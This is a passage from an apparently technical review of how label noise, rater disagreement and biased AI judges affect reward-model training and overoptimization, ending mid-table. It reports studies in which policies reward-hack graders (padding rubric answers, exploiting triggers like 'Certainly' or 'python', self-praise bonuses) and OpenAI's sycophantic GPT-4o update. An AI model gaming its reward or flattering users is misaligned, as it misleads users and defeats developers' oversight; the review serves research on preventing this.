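The peak gain clearly grows far more slowly than M or √M, even with a third of the labels reversed. The evidence that it grows with the square root of log M rather than with log M itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, the two curves fit almost equally well, with log M slightly better on the noisy results. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the square root fit better by a statistically significant margin. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy results fit less tightly because the errors take more comparisons to average out.

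Replacing best-of-n with the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, computed by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers in proportion to exp(reward/λ), gave similar results. The gold rewards were not normally distributed, at least for the four prompts examined, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend closely on normality. But neither method trains a policy, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much farther from the reference.

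These fits concern the height of the peak, but its position matters more for deciding how hard to optimize, and the evidence on position is thin. The appendix plots curves for clean and noisy labels at four dataset sizes, but Aouad and colleagues don't report the KL divergence at which each curve peaks or how much noise lowers it. The experiment also could not test a budget of log M on the larger datasets, because best-of-8,192 reaches only 8.0 nats, while log M is 12.6 nats at 300,000 comparisons.

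The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. A developer who asked more raters to label the same pairs might see a smaller benefit.

Even so, the rule suggests how much agreement should matter. Suppose two dimensions have 100,000 labels each, with agreement rates of 80% and 63%. By the earlier formula for random flips, the labels are equivalent to about 60,000 and 26,000 error-free ones, whose natural logarithms are 11.0 and 10.2. If the budget depends on this logarithm, the less reliable dimension should get only 0.8 nats less. Aouad and colleagues don't derive this adjustment, and it applies only to random errors. But if it is roughly right, cutting the budget in proportion to agreement would be far too severe for a dimension with plenty of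 data.

### What flipped labels do to final quality

Other studies keep the amount of data fixed and vary only the flip rate. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies. They labeled the data with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model and reversed between 5% and 50% of the labels. They measured how often the trained policy beat the reference policy according to the gold reward.

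Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of flips lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the reference more than half the time at a flip rate of 45%, but it did worse than the reference when the labels were completely random. This fits the theory of random flips, in which the number of labels needed rises by a factor of 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

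The researchers also compared three kinds of noise. The simulated rater either made mistakes at a uniform rate, followed the Bradley–Terry model, or saw each gold score with a normally distributed error. The last two produce more wrong labels on pairs with similar gold scores. At the same overall flip rate, all three had similar effects on the win rate. Dropping pairs with similar gold scores helped with the last two kinds of noise but did nothing for uniform flips, which are just as common among pairs with very different scores. With a suitable threshold, training on less than half the pairs gave better results than training on all of them. The filter used the gold reward itself, so a real developer would have to estimate which pairs are close.

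Reward models can look more robust to label noise than the policies trained on them. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing is right half the time. If a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 63%, it keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

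As the flip rate rose, the predicted preferences also moved toward 50%, which is the compression of reward gaps that the theory predicts. In one case this made the model's confidence more realistic, reducing its average calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Shen and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models, so they did not measure how far a policy could safely optimize them.

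Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, found a larger effect on a curated dataset. A reward model scored 83.9% on a standard benchmark when trained on the original labels, 69.4% after they flipped 20% of the labels and 60.6% after they flipped 40%. They also tested the corrected loss, which subtracts the loss for the opposite label. At a flip rate of 20%, it raised average accuracy across several datasets and tests from 67.8% to 70.0%. At 40%, it averaged 62.3%, slightly below the 62.8% of ordinary training, so the correction may be least dependable when labels are very noisy, which is when a developer would most want it.

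Their own method, which trains two reward models together, worked better. Each model selects the other's training pairs by discarding those with the highest loss. The method reached 74.2% and 68.2% at the two flip rates. Letting one model filter its own data was less effective, because the model tends to keep labels that match its existing mistakes. So even when low agreement comes from random error, a developer can sometimes improve the reward without buying more labels or reducing optimization pressure.

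In experiments with automatic checks, tolerance for wrong labels depended on the task and the model. In this training, a policy earns a reward when its answer matches a stored solution. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some stored solutions with the model's own most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% made little difference in most settings, and a Qwen model tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science. But on graph problems, the Qwen model did worse once half the solutions were wrong.

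*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise and reported measurable losses at 20% to 30%. At 50% noise, several improved training algorithms still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below a standard algorithm trained on clean data. The errors in the first study were partly systematic, since they consistently rewarded a mistake the model was already prone to make. Neither result can be converted directly into a flip rate for preferences, but both are reasons not to use one tolerance for every dimension.

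### Whether noise brings the peak forward

The most direct evidence on how label noise affects overoptimization comes from an experiment designed for another purpose. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves with openly available models. They could draw at most 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, and found the decline in gold reward hard to observe within that range, so they flipped 25% of the labels to make it visible. This suggests that noise moved the peak to a smaller KL divergence, or at least made the fall after it steeper, although they didn't measure the shift.

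They chose 25% because human raters often disagree on about a quarter of pairs. If errors are independent, though, that much disagreement implies a flip rate of only about 15%, and a flip rate of 25% would make raters disagree on about 38% of pairs. The experiment therefore used considerably more noise than human disagreement implies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a more typical flip rate of 15%. The gold reward fell for every algorithm tested, but a method designed to prevent overoptimization still prevented it.

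The peak can also differ between reward models trained on identical labels. Coste and colleagues trained five copies on the same clean data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Some overoptimized, but the one with the highest validation loss did not. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. If copies trained on the same labels can differ this much, agreement and validation loss are not enough to predict the peak for a particular reward model.

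Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model without added label noise and another with 30% of the labels reversed, then used reinforcement learning to optimize a policy against each. A third reward model served as the gold reward. The gold reward kept rising in the run without added noise but fell late in the noisy run. The final policies had win rates of 74.3% without added noise and 48.7% with it.

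This looks like an earlier peak, but the policy in the noisy run also moved farther from the reference, so its gold reward may have declined because it passed a peak that the clean run hadn't yet reached. Comparing gold rewards at the same KL divergence would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues plot both quantities against training time. The larger movement is surprising, since random flips should shrink reward gaps and keep the policy closer to the reference. One possible reason is that some reinforcement learning algorithms rescale rewards during training, which would undo the shrinkage. If so, developers couldn't rely on noise to limit how far the policy moves.

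If noise does make quality peak earlier, a stronger KL penalty should help policies that would otherwise be optimized past the peak. Coste and colleagues found that with 25% of labels flipped, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of λ = 0.2 to prevent the decline, which significantly reduced the quality the policy reached. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that larger KL coefficients in DPO generally did nothing to offset the noise and sometimes made results worse on the summarization task.

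The DPO result doesn't rule out an earlier peak. The main experiments already used a coefficient of 0.5, above the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2, so the policies had probably not moved far enough to reach a peak. Random flips also reduce how far DPO moves a policy at a given coefficient. Raising the coefficient in response to noise therefore restricted policies that could still have improved.

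## Experiments and a deployed case with judges that err in one direction

AI judges usually err toward approval, unlike random label flips, which push a reward in no particular direction. For example, a judge may accept an answer that only mentions a topic when the criterion requires a specific claim. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that such mistakes only add noise when a judge grades a fixed set of answers. During training, they become an incentive, and the policy learns to write what the judge wrongly accepts.

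### A weaker and a stronger judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the most direct evidence that a less reliable signal stops helping sooner. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medicine and science, using rubric scores from either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. All runs used identical settings and a light KL penalty (λ = 0.01). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers on the same criteria, but their grades were not used in training.

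The first three figures in the table compare each judge with the panel's majority on the untrained policy's answers. For the last figure, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit at every 25th training step and measured what share the whole panel rejected.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | New credits the panel rejected |
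|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39% → 65% |
| Weaker, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63% → 75% |
| Stronger, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Stronger, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise under the weaker judge could happen without exploitation. Suppose 60 of 100 criteria are unmet and the judge credits a random 10% of them at each check, producing about five new false credits each time. If the policy also meets 10 more criteria between checks, a third of the new credits are false. When its progress slows to three more criteria between checks, the false share rises to nearly two-thirds. But random errors would not explain why the weaker judge's own score kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to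 0.36 by step 450.

Scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, followed a similar course. Under the weaker judge, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, but by its own figures the loss is about a fifth. Under the stronger judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450.

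A developer who had only the weaker judge would therefore have done better to stop at step 200, which would have saved about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Switching to the stronger judge added more than 2.5 points beyond that. The stronger judge was already ahead at step 200, so limiting optimization recovered less than half of the points lost by using the weaker judge.

It is hard to tell when to stop training, because the weaker judge's score peaked at or near the end. The researchers propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. But it tracks progress toward meeting the rubric, so it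 probably wouldn't reveal a fault in the rubric.

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher panel scores in medicine but did not solve the problem. The share of new credits that the panel rejected still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Why this is not a clean test of agreement

The two judges differed in much more than their agreement rates, and the experiment had only one training run for each judge in each subject. Most of the weaker judge's errors were false credits, which a policy can learn to get. The stronger judge also erred toward approval, and in medicine about 60% of each judge's errors were false credits. The weaker judge gave more of them, and they may have been easier to get. The results can't separate the effects of these differences.

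The percentages show how often a judge matched a better reference, which is closer to validity than inter-rater agreement is. The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits by cause and found nearly the same mix of causes for both judges. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, and in 29% it accepted a related or vaguer claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors. Judges with the same weaknesses can agree on a wrong verdict, so their agreement would overstate their accuracy.

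The same concern applies to the panel. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. The researchers who ran the experiment therefore also compared the judges with medical and science experts, using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The weaker judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, the stronger one 80.2 and 80.1, and the panel members 79.4 to 81.3. The weaker and stronger judges were only 4 to 6 points apart, yet the HealthBench score declined in one judge's run and held steady in the other's. This comparison doesn't establish a general threshold for how much agreement is enough.

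### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Experiments with random errors show how much of the damage the error rate alone could explain. For pass-or-fail rewards, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a single number to describe a judge:

J = share of good answers that pass − share of bad answers that pass

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. If both kinds of answer have the same error rate ε, J equals 1 − 2ε, the factor by which random flips shrink a learned preference. The paper's model of training predicts that errors slow the policy's learning without changing its final accuracy when J is above zero, and that the policy gets steadily worse when J is below zero. In an experiment that trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write code, with artificial errors added to the judge's verdicts, the switch from learning to decline occurred at zero, as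 predicted.

GPT-4o-mini was far from that boundary. The panel's scores suggest that the untrained policy met about a quarter of the medical criteria. If so, the judge passed 73% of met criteria and 14% of unmet ones, so J was about 0.6. A similar estimate for science, with 30% of criteria met, gives almost the same J. The theory covers verdicts on whole answers, so it applies only loosely to verdicts on single criteria, but random errors of that size should have slowed training without making the HealthBench score fall back.

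The claim that final accuracy stays the same assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi explain that with a penalty, the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so longer training may never close the gap. A developer who responds to random errors by strengthening the penalty can therefore cause a permanent loss of accuracy when the errors alone would only have slowed training.

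How errors are grouped matters even when they are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and used the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They added noise by inverting the results for all answers to a question together, on a randomly chosen share of occasions. When that share was 20% or less, the validation score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards. The score was two points below the clean result at 30% noise and fell sharply at 40% and above. Given the confidence intervals, the true losses could be somewhat larger. Inverting results for individual answers did more harm. At 10% noise, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they inverted the results for all answers to a question together.

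They also replaced the unit tests with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. These are single runs, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made. Still, the smaller judge lowered the score far more than random inversion at 30% did.

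*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the pattern of errors more cleanly. It trained two small models on arithmetic with an exact checker, then introduced specific faults into the checker. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. A fault that rejected correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed learning, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Faults that approved wrong answers were worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the policy learned to write code-like text with a made-up result, and accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% for the "python" fault, compared with 85.6% for the correct checker.

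The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A rare trigger can do enormous damage once the policy finds it, and in one comparison a fault with a lower error rate caused a collapse while a related fault with a higher rate caused only a plateau. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. An inconsistent bias can therefore be safer than a consistent one, although a rule based on agreement would rank the consistent one as safer.

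In a test closer to preference training, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to an AI judge. The judge scored answers by its usual rubric, then added 0.5 points to any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They tried four biases on each of two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias after 68 to 478 steps. In the other two it never did, possibly because it too rarely produced the feature by chance.

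The bonus was the same size in every run, so its size can't explain why the policy learned some biases sooner than others. The policy learned a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction-following dataset, it learned a preference for certain words at step 116, but didn't learn a preference for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, until step 478. The worst medical run ended with a HealthBench score of 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the added bias. A single KL budget would have been too tight for some of the eight runs and too loose for others.

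Some systematic errors are beyond the policy's control, such as wrong entries in an answer key. Their effect lies between the other two, since they lower accuracy gradually and rarely cause a collapse. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* examined real human errors in a dataset of database queries. The researchers corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples, and models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. The study also helps explain some earlier reports that training tolerates completely wrong answers, because at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one widely used dataset were right.

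Accuracy is still useful as a coarse guide. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than it had been before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But accuracy measured on a fixed set of answers goes out of date. In another study, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

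### Better judging can still produce worse answers

The stronger judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* applied the rubric well, but higher rubric scores did not mean better answers. The panel of three models preferred the trained medical policy to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

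The rubrics are the likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including certain content, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A judge can apply such a rubric perfectly and still reward padding. HealthBench has a milder form of this imbalance, so the steady HealthBench score under the stronger judge is weaker evidence of quality than it appears. The stronger judge did reduce the harm. With the weaker judge, overall quality fell more than twice as far in medicine and about five times as far in science.

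*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those it trained on. On separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missing decision with easier points. In a test on untrained answers, naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9.

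Reducing optimization helped little, since a stronger KL penalty restored the physician score only once the policy had stopped learning. Grouping the same criteria so that several had to be met together recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version of this method also rewrote each group as one requirement with a condition for automatic failure, and it raised the physician score to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. The physician score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1, but the result shows that a better reward can improve both scores at once, which a stronger KL penalty with the bad reward did not do here.

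Yu and colleagues try to reduce the judge's errors directly. When a criterion concerns a checkable value, such as a time or a number, a model only extracts the value from the answer, and ordinary code checks it. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. In their audits, this reduced the false credits a policy could exploit. The method can't help with criteria such as tone, which often have the lowest agreement.

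### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a similar rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, graded answers to questions from outside the training data. In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. At that point the training judge's errors had become almost entirely one-sided, with more than 40% of all criteria wrongly credited and at most 2.5% wrongly rejected.

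Their remedy removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, whether or not the judge's verdicts on them are stable. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria. Over many steps, every criterion keeps roughly its original share of the reward, so the method does not deliberately reduce optimization pressure on any of them. It makes narrow tricks less reliable, because an answer that gains from a single criterion gets that reward only when the criterion stays in, while a broadly better answer usually scores well on whatever remains.

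| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak. A policy stopped at the peak would have scored higher than any of these later averages, so the method is most useful to a developer who can't tell where the peak is. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a late average of 27.7%, slightly worse than dropping none.

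The improvement in science is large, but the one in medicine may be due to chance. Nearly all the results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one run with 50% dropout, on a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, and the late averages were 26.2% and 23.1%. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the two-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter model in the table.

They also tried a version of POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the judge's verdicts vary most between answers. Its late average of 27.0% was the lowest of any medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model. Varied verdicts can mean that a criterion distinguishes good answers from bad ones, or that only some answers use the trick that satisfies the judge. If the second explanation is right, the method increased pressure on the criteria where pressure was already doing harm.

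### The GPT-4o rollback

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began reversing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

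OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change in them could have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores half a point lower than an honest one on the primary reward and one point higher on user ratings, and λ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the honest one by 0.6 if the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and user ratings 0.3, and by 2.7 if the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A smaller weight on user ratings could have prevented the problem in this example, but the developer would have needed a reason to choose it.

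Agreement statistics probably wouldn't have provided that reason. A thumbs-up comes from one user about one conversation, so there is usually no second rating to compare. If OpenAI had shown the same answers to many users and most had enjoyed the flattery, the high agreement would have been a reason to give the signal more weight. Readers outside the conversation might have disliked the flattery, and their disagreement would have been a warning. But outsiders also disagree about answers tailored to someone else's harmless tastes, so low agreement alone would not have shown that flattery was the cause.

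The checks before release had a similar weakness. Small-scale user tests looked good, but OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, so the tests relied partly on the same signal that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

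Some expert testers, who judged the model differently from the users in the trial, did warn that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation before release measured it. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial users had liked it. It has since added sycophancy evaluations and committed to blocking a launch over concerns like the testers' even when the user tests look good.

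## Experiments with real disagreement among human raters

When raters disagree about real answers, researchers don't know which labels are wrong, or whether any are, but they can count how many raters preferred each answer. Some have trained models only on pairs of answers that raters agreed about, and others have given those pairs more weight. If low agreement is a good reason to optimize less, both approaches should produce better models than treating all pairs equally.

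### Choosing pairs by agreement

Gooding and Mansoor used the human comparisons of Reddit summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the highest-agreement pairs, the lowest-agreement pairs, a mix that matched the spread of agreement in the full dataset, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the least accurate. That poor result doesn't show why the raters disagreed, because when votes split almost evenly, the recorded label is close to random whatever caused the split.

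They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries on four qualities. The table shows the correlations (Kendall's τ):

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

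The highest-agreement set produced the best judge of whether a summary matched its source, but a weaker judge of whether it was well organized and covered the important points. Filtering by agreement may therefore change which qualities a reward model measures, and so shift optimization pressure between them even if nobody changes their weights. However, some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance, since the random and mixed sets had similar spreads of agreement but correlations with factual consistency of 0.69 and 0.35.

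Gooding and Mansoor then optimized a small policy against each reward model and measured how much its summaries overlapped with reference summaries. The mixed set again gave the best results and the lowest-agreement set the worst. With the highest-agreement set, two of the three overlap scores did not improve. They suspect that a reward model learns superficial signs of quality from easy pairs.

Later experiments found little difference between high-agreement pairs and random ones. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) used social media posts that six people had each labeled as sexist or not, and trained models with DPO to prefer the majority's label. GPT-4o's macro-F1 score rose from 0.724 to 0.821 when they trained it on all 5,536 posts, and it also reached 0.821 with only 1,661 posts, all of them unanimous. But training on a random half of the posts gave 0.814, close to the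 0.819 from a half chosen mainly by agreement.

With only 554 posts, selecting by agreement could even do harm. A small Llama model scored 0.512 after training on unanimous posts and 0.543 after training on random ones. The harm disappeared when the selected posts kept the original mix of unanimous and split votes. The only result that supports a strict filter comes from the extreme case, in which GPT-4o was trained on the 665 posts with 3–3 votes and scored 0.653, worse than before training.

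Agreement was more useful for deciding when the model should leave a post to a human moderator. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 82.8% to 96.2% when it could skip the half of the posts with the lowest reliability scores, which depended mostly on the raters' agreement. Some of that gain is automatic, since a post with a split vote has no clear right answer. A deployed model also wouldn't have the raters' votes, and when a second model predicted agreement from the text instead, accuracy was 88.7%.

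Meta found a similar pattern in a commercial product. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the training of AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three people judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the team trained reward models on three versions of the data:

| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs | Accuracy on one random label per pair |
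|---|---|---|
| No training on these labels | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 60.2% |

Rater agreement made little difference for training labels but mattered a lot for test labels, because noisy test labels hid most of the progress. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement standards than engagement does.

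The same team does limit optimization, but it bases the limit on signs of overoptimization, not on rater agreement. According to the reward model, the twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, the depth of users' engagement then fell by 2.9%. The team now aims to keep the win rate below 65%.

### Margins and vote counts

Instead of discarding contested pairs, a developer can use the strength of a preference to decide how far apart two scores should be. Meta did this for Llama 2, its 2023 open model. As Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, raters reported whether the better answer was significantly or only slightly better, and their reports set a margin m in the reward model's loss:

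loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) − m)))

If the preferred answer A scores one point higher than the other answer, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. A larger margin therefore makes training push the scores further apart. In Llama 2, the margin reflected how strongly a rater preferred an answer, which is different from how many raters agreed, since one person can strongly prefer an answer that most people dislike.

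Padmakumar and colleagues based the margin on agreement instead. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. New human votes would have been too expensive, so they sampled ten judgments per pair from a language model. To test the result, they asked three people to estimate how ten users would split on each of 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs with a single right answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The test was small, used estimates in place of real votes, and did not include training a policy.

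Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, turn votes into a target probability:

target = (votes for A + 1) / (votes for A + votes for B + 2)

A 101–9 vote gives a target of 0.91, and a 15–14 vote gives 0.52. The added constants move the target toward 0.5, with a larger effect when there are fewer votes, so a 2–0 vote gives 0.75 while a 20–0 vote gives 0.95.

A target limits optimization differently from a weight. With a target of 0.6, the loss is lowest when A leads by 0.41 points and rises if the lead grows further. A smaller weight on an ordinary DPO pair only reduces the pair's influence relative to others, and its loss still keeps falling as the gap widens.

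Cho and colleagues tested their method on Reddit comments, using each comment's votes. The table shows how often the trained policy beat the starting policy on general instructions. It includes the corrected loss from *Provably Robust DPO*, which strengthens learned preferences to make up for label errors, and the cautious loss, which weakens them.

| Training method | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Llama, 7 billion parameters |
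|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| Corrected loss, assuming 10% flips | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Corrected loss, assuming 30% flips | 49.9% | 26.6% |
| Cautious loss, assuming 10% flips | 51.6% | 35.0% |
| Cautious loss, assuming 30% flips | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Targets from vote counts | 57.1% | 55.4% |

The corrected loss worked best in the earlier film-review experiment, where researchers had flipped labels at random, but with real votes it did worse than ordinary DPO on both models. The Llama results suggest that ordinary DPO had optimized too hard, since the trained policy usually lost to its own starting point, and the more cautious loss reversed most of that decline. On Pythia, where ordinary DPO had worked, the more cautious loss scored about six points lower. Only the vote-based targets did well on both models, although their lead on Pythia is within the margin of error. Reddit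 votes are also a rough measure of preference, because a comment can collect more votes simply by appearing earlier.

### Estimating which raters to trust

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which estimates how reliable each rater is instead of counting every vote equally. It then infers the correct label for each pair and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

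RGPO converts each judgment into a vote for answer A, answer B or a tie. It then estimates how often each rater gives each kind of vote when the true preference is A, B or a tie. Because the true preferences are unknown, RGPO infers the likely ones from the votes and its current estimates of rater reliability, then uses them to update those estimates. It repeats both steps until the results settle.

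Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and ignore ties. The first prefers A and the other two prefer B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of A are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

A therefore has an 80% probability of being right, and RGPO overrules the majority vote. It drops pairs when a tie is the most likely true label. In the MultiPref dataset, this method classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting.

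To set the weights, RGPO sets aside tie votes and counts each remaining vote in proportion to the rater's reliability. If p is the resulting share of the vote for A, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, so 1 − H measures agreement. RGPO then rescales this measure to ½(tanh(1 − H) + 1) and multiplies the pair's loss by the result. With equally reliable raters:

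| Vote | Entropy H | 1 − H | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Rescaling reduces the weight of a unanimous pair from 34 times that of a 3–2 pair to 1.7 times. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, the rescaled weights gave a length-adjusted win rate of 38.3%, compared with 35.5% for the unscaled weights and 35.6% for ordinary DPO. Nearly eliminating the influence of contested pairs therefore brought no benefit here. Huang and colleagues explain that the unscaled weights were so small overall that they weakened training.

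The main test used Llama-3-8B and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Llama's win rate was 36.9% before training, 43.7% after DPO on MultiPref and 46.6% after DPO with RGPO. Across three training algorithms, two models and two datasets, RGPO raised the Arena-Hard score in 10 of 12 comparisons, and four of the increases were statistically significant. One of the two declines was on Qwen2.5-7B, where adding RGPO to DPO lowered the score from 78.2% to 77.1%. On HelpSteer2, RGPO raised Llama's DPO score from 35.0% to 36.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.9%.

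Huang and colleagues also tested the parts separately, again with Llama and MultiPref:

| Labels and weights | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
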